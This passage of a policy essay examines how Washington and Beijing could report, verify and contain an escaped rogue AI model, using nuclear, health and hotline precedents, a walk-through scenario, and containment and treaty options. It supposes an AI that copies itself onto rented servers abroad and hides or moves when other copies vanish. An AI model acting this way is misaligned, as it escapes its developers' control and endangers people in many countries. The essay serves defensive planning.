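Direct lines between Washington and Beijing have a worse record. Lim and Kok recall that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Refusing to answer was a way of showing anger, which suggests that the AI channel needs technical staff who must reply even when their leaders won't.

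The nuclear convention has a clearer trigger than the hotline, and governments usually comply with it when they could not hide an accident anyway. Japan informed the International Atomic Energy Agency within hours of the Fukushima accident in 2011, when television crews were already filming the damage. In autumn 2017, monitors across Europe detected small amounts of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, most likely to the Mayak reprocessing plant, but Russia denied any accident there. The convention also lets countries decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and governments would probably want the same freedom for military AI.

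The health rules are the most detailed. Their four questions are whether an outbreak is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. The WHO can also follow up reports from journalists and doctors, and governments must answer its questions within 24 hours. On January 1, 2020, the WHO asked China about the pneumonia cases in Wuhan, and it received an answer on January 3.

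Governments that honestly report an escaped AI model may regret it. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had banned flights from southern Africa. Its foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill at genetic sequencing. Other countries could similarly block the AI services of a country that reports an escaped model, even if the model has already spread everywhere.

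In these cases, whether states report an incident seems to depend less on how detailed the rules are than on whether others will find out anyway. Fallout drifts over borders, and sick travellers turn up in foreign hospitals. A rogue AI on rented servers may leave no sign that outsiders would recognise, so a government could fairly easily keep it quiet. Governments could reduce the temptation to hide an incident by promising not to impose export bans or sanctions if the AI's owner reports it promptly.

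### What planners propose

In 2025, RAND researchers described how governments could prepare for a loss of control over AI. They divided the work into detection, escalation (deciding who must know and how serious it is) and containment. They recommended agreeing on a definition and warning signs, deciding how developers report to governments, and preparing containment measures in advance. Most of this is ordinary emergency planning, and a country can start on it without a rival's permission.

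Detection is the hardest part to plan. The experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* concluded that public information can't confirm a loss of control by itself. But it could still prompt a check. For example, if researchers in a third country noticed strange purchases of computing power, they could ask both governments to look into it, as the WHO does when it hears rumours of an outbreak.

Chinese proposals overlap with RAND's. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel needs named contacts, incident categories and emergency procedures. He thinks the two sides need only acknowledge their shared vulnerabilities, and don't have to trust each other first. Another Tsinghua researcher has suggested joint or parallel exercises and talks about terminology. The Center for International Security and Strategy, where Sun works, warns that governments could easily mistake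 an AI cyber incident for deliberate escalation, and shared incident categories would help only if they included "cause unknown".

China also added AI safety to its national emergency plan in 2025, and in April of that year Xi called for systems to monitor AI, give early warning and respond to emergencies. The United States would therefore have Chinese emergency planners to talk to, although they may not be the same people as the trade officials who negotiated the channel.

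A statement from Venice in September 2024 went further. Its signatories, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, one of China's most respected computer scientists, proposed an international body to bring national AI safety authorities together and ensure that each country made minimum preparations, including a register of advanced models and agreed tripwires. A register would save time when an unknown model turned up on a server, but only if it included unreleased models, which companies are least willing to describe.

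### Measures that damage everyone

If containment failed and copies of the rogue AI spread worldwide, governments would have only drastic options left, such as setting off nuclear explosions in space, shutting down the internet or using specialised software to hunt the AI. Vermeer found all three unreliable, and each would also hurt countries that had no part in the decision.

The effects of a nuclear explosion in space cross borders. In 1962, an American test high above the Pacific put out street lights in Hawaii, more than 1,000 kilometres away, and damaged several satellites, including Britain's first. The world now depends on thousands of satellites, and a pulse that might knock out a data centre could also disable a hospital. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits such explosions, although China never signed it.

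An internet shutdown would interrupt payments, deliveries and the defenders' communications. No government has a single switch for it, because thousands of companies in nearly every country run parts of the network, and they built it to keep working when parts of it fail. A rogue AI could also keep running on disconnected machines until the internet came back. Software that hunts for copies of the rogue AI would do less damage, but it would have to enter computers abroad, whose owners couldn't easily distinguish it from the rogue AI. It might also get out of control.

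These measures therefore need agreement from many states, both to work and to avoid being mistaken for acts of war. Suppose 20 countries host nearly all the large data centres, and each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing to a shutdown within a day. The chance that all 20 agree is only about 12%. But governments influence each other, so if Washington and Beijing agreed early, many of the others could follow.

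### One alert from start to finish

Suppose a copy of an unreleased American model escapes and rents computers in several countries, including some from a Chinese cloud company.

The developer notices that its model is missing some restrictions on one server, and an American intelligence agency sees unusual traffic at the Chinese data centre. Both countries have detection tools, but no organisation monitors both countries' networks. The agency's evidence comes from secret access to the data centre, so a warning could expose the spying. If Washington doesn't explain how it knows, Beijing will wonder whether the Americans put the model there.

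*Verification* means confirming that the traffic comes from the missing model and that nobody is directing it. American officials can compare the traffic with the developer's records, but they have no agreed test for telling an escaped model from one that Chinese hackers stole and are now running. They would take the possibility of theft seriously. In September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Lim and Kok. China called the accusation groundless. Beijing can't inspect the developer's records, so it would have to trust the American conclusion.

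The Americans then have to decide whether to send the warning. An agreed channel formally exists, but using it would reveal to Beijing that one of the best American models is on a Chinese server. Export controls and company security are meant partly to keep China from getting such models. No published rule requires Washington to report the escape, and it would be tempted to say nothing or to try to delete the copy secretly, which the Chinese would see as an attack if they noticed.

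A warning about a rogue AI has to reach someone who can act on it. Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket launch in January 1995, but the notice didn't reach the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was switched on. Regular drills would show whether an AI alert gets from the person who answers the hotline to the cloud company that has to act on it.

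A checkable detail would make the warning much more convincing. Suppose Chinese analysts initially see a 1% chance that such an AI is in their networks. They think Washington would send a warning 60% of the time if the AI were there, and 2% of the time if it weren't, by mistake or as a trick. The warning alone raises their estimate to about 23%. If the warning describes a trace they can look for on their own machines, and only one false warning in 20 would pass that check, finding the trace raises their estimate to about 86%.

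Beijing must then decide whether to shut the machines down at once or study them first. Washington wants the copy deleted and worries that Chinese engineers will keep the model. Beijing may want to examine it to protect other networks and to learn from it. Neither government has published rules that require shutting down the machines, preserving evidence or reporting back. They could agree in advance that the host country will cut the power immediately and wipe the disks while engineers from both sides, or from a third country, watch. Even then, nobody could prove that China hadn't copied the model in the first hour. Washington might accept that risk if the model was spreading fast, but probably not for a single copy that wasn't spreading.

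Governments have to act at roughly the same time, because a copy of the rogue AI that sees other copies disappear may hide or move. Each government can order a search on its own territory, much as the navies off Somalia escorted their own convoys. But governments have published no plan for choosing a start time, dividing up third countries or confirming that the search is finished. Chinese commanders who see American cyber units become active at the agreed hour may fear that the emergency is a cover for something else. The planned military memorandum could help if each side used it to say beforehand which units would take part and what they wouldn't touch.

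### Standing forces and treaties

Some people want states to prepare their whole response in advance, with joint teams or a treaty that inspectors can enforce. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers superintelligence extremely dangerous, published a draft treaty in 2025. It would limit the computing power anyone could use to train a model, and require countries to keep large collections of AI chips where inspectors could monitor them. A proposed "conditional" treaty would instead let development continue until national safety institutes judged that a loss of control was close, and then require every member to halt.

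The register of chips would probably be the most useful part in an emergency. Defenders could use it to find the large computers where a rogue AI could run at full strength, and inspectors who visit regularly could recognise an unauthorised model more quickly. A conditional halt would depend on somebody noticing the danger before the AI escaped, which developers failed to do several times in 2026.

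Critics reasonably worry that inspections could expose secrets. An inspector who can confirm what a data centre is running may also learn how a rival trains its models. A list of every large site would be useful to the rogue AI, and would give rivals targets if they carried out the threats of mutual sabotage discussed earlier. Equipment that reports only whether a site is following the rules could limit what inspections reveal, but both sides would have to trust it.

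False alarms are another problem. If a joint system monitored 1,000 large data centres, and each produced one false alarm every ten years, officials would receive about two a week. They would soon stop treating each one as an emergency. A government could also raise a false alarm deliberately to make a competitor shut down profitable systems, and an intruder with access to the link could do the same.

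The objection about control applies mainly to joint forces. If a shared team had authority to disable any data centre, each government would ask who commanded it, and the country that supplied the best AI systems would have most of the influence. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let the other lead a team with access to its military suppliers. Chinese officials also prefer a broader forum. When asked in September about the US-China dialogue on AI, a foreign ministry spokesman said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

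Rival states have run a joint warning centre before, to guard against a software problem. At the end of 1999, Russian and American officers watched missile-warning data together at a base in Colorado, in case the year-2000 computer fault caused a false alarm. They saw short-range missiles that Russia was firing at Chechnya, and nobody mistook them for an attack on the United States. The two presidents agreed the next year to open a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened, partly because of disputes over taxes and legal liability.

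Inspection rights can go unused too. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of a suspected site in another member state. No member demanded one in the first 25 years after the convention took effect in 1997, despite several public accusations of cheating. Governments may have feared finding nothing, or provoking an inspection in return. An AI treaty that relied on one rival to demand a search of another's data centre could have the same problem in the first days of an emergency, when the evidence would be weak.

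Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. That could include the format of an alert, a list of incident classes and the names of people who can be reached at any hour. The two governments could then test the line between them every week and run the same exercise in both capitals. None of this would require either side to open a data centre to the other. The hardest problem in the imagined alert would remain, because Washington would still have to tell Beijing where to find its best model.
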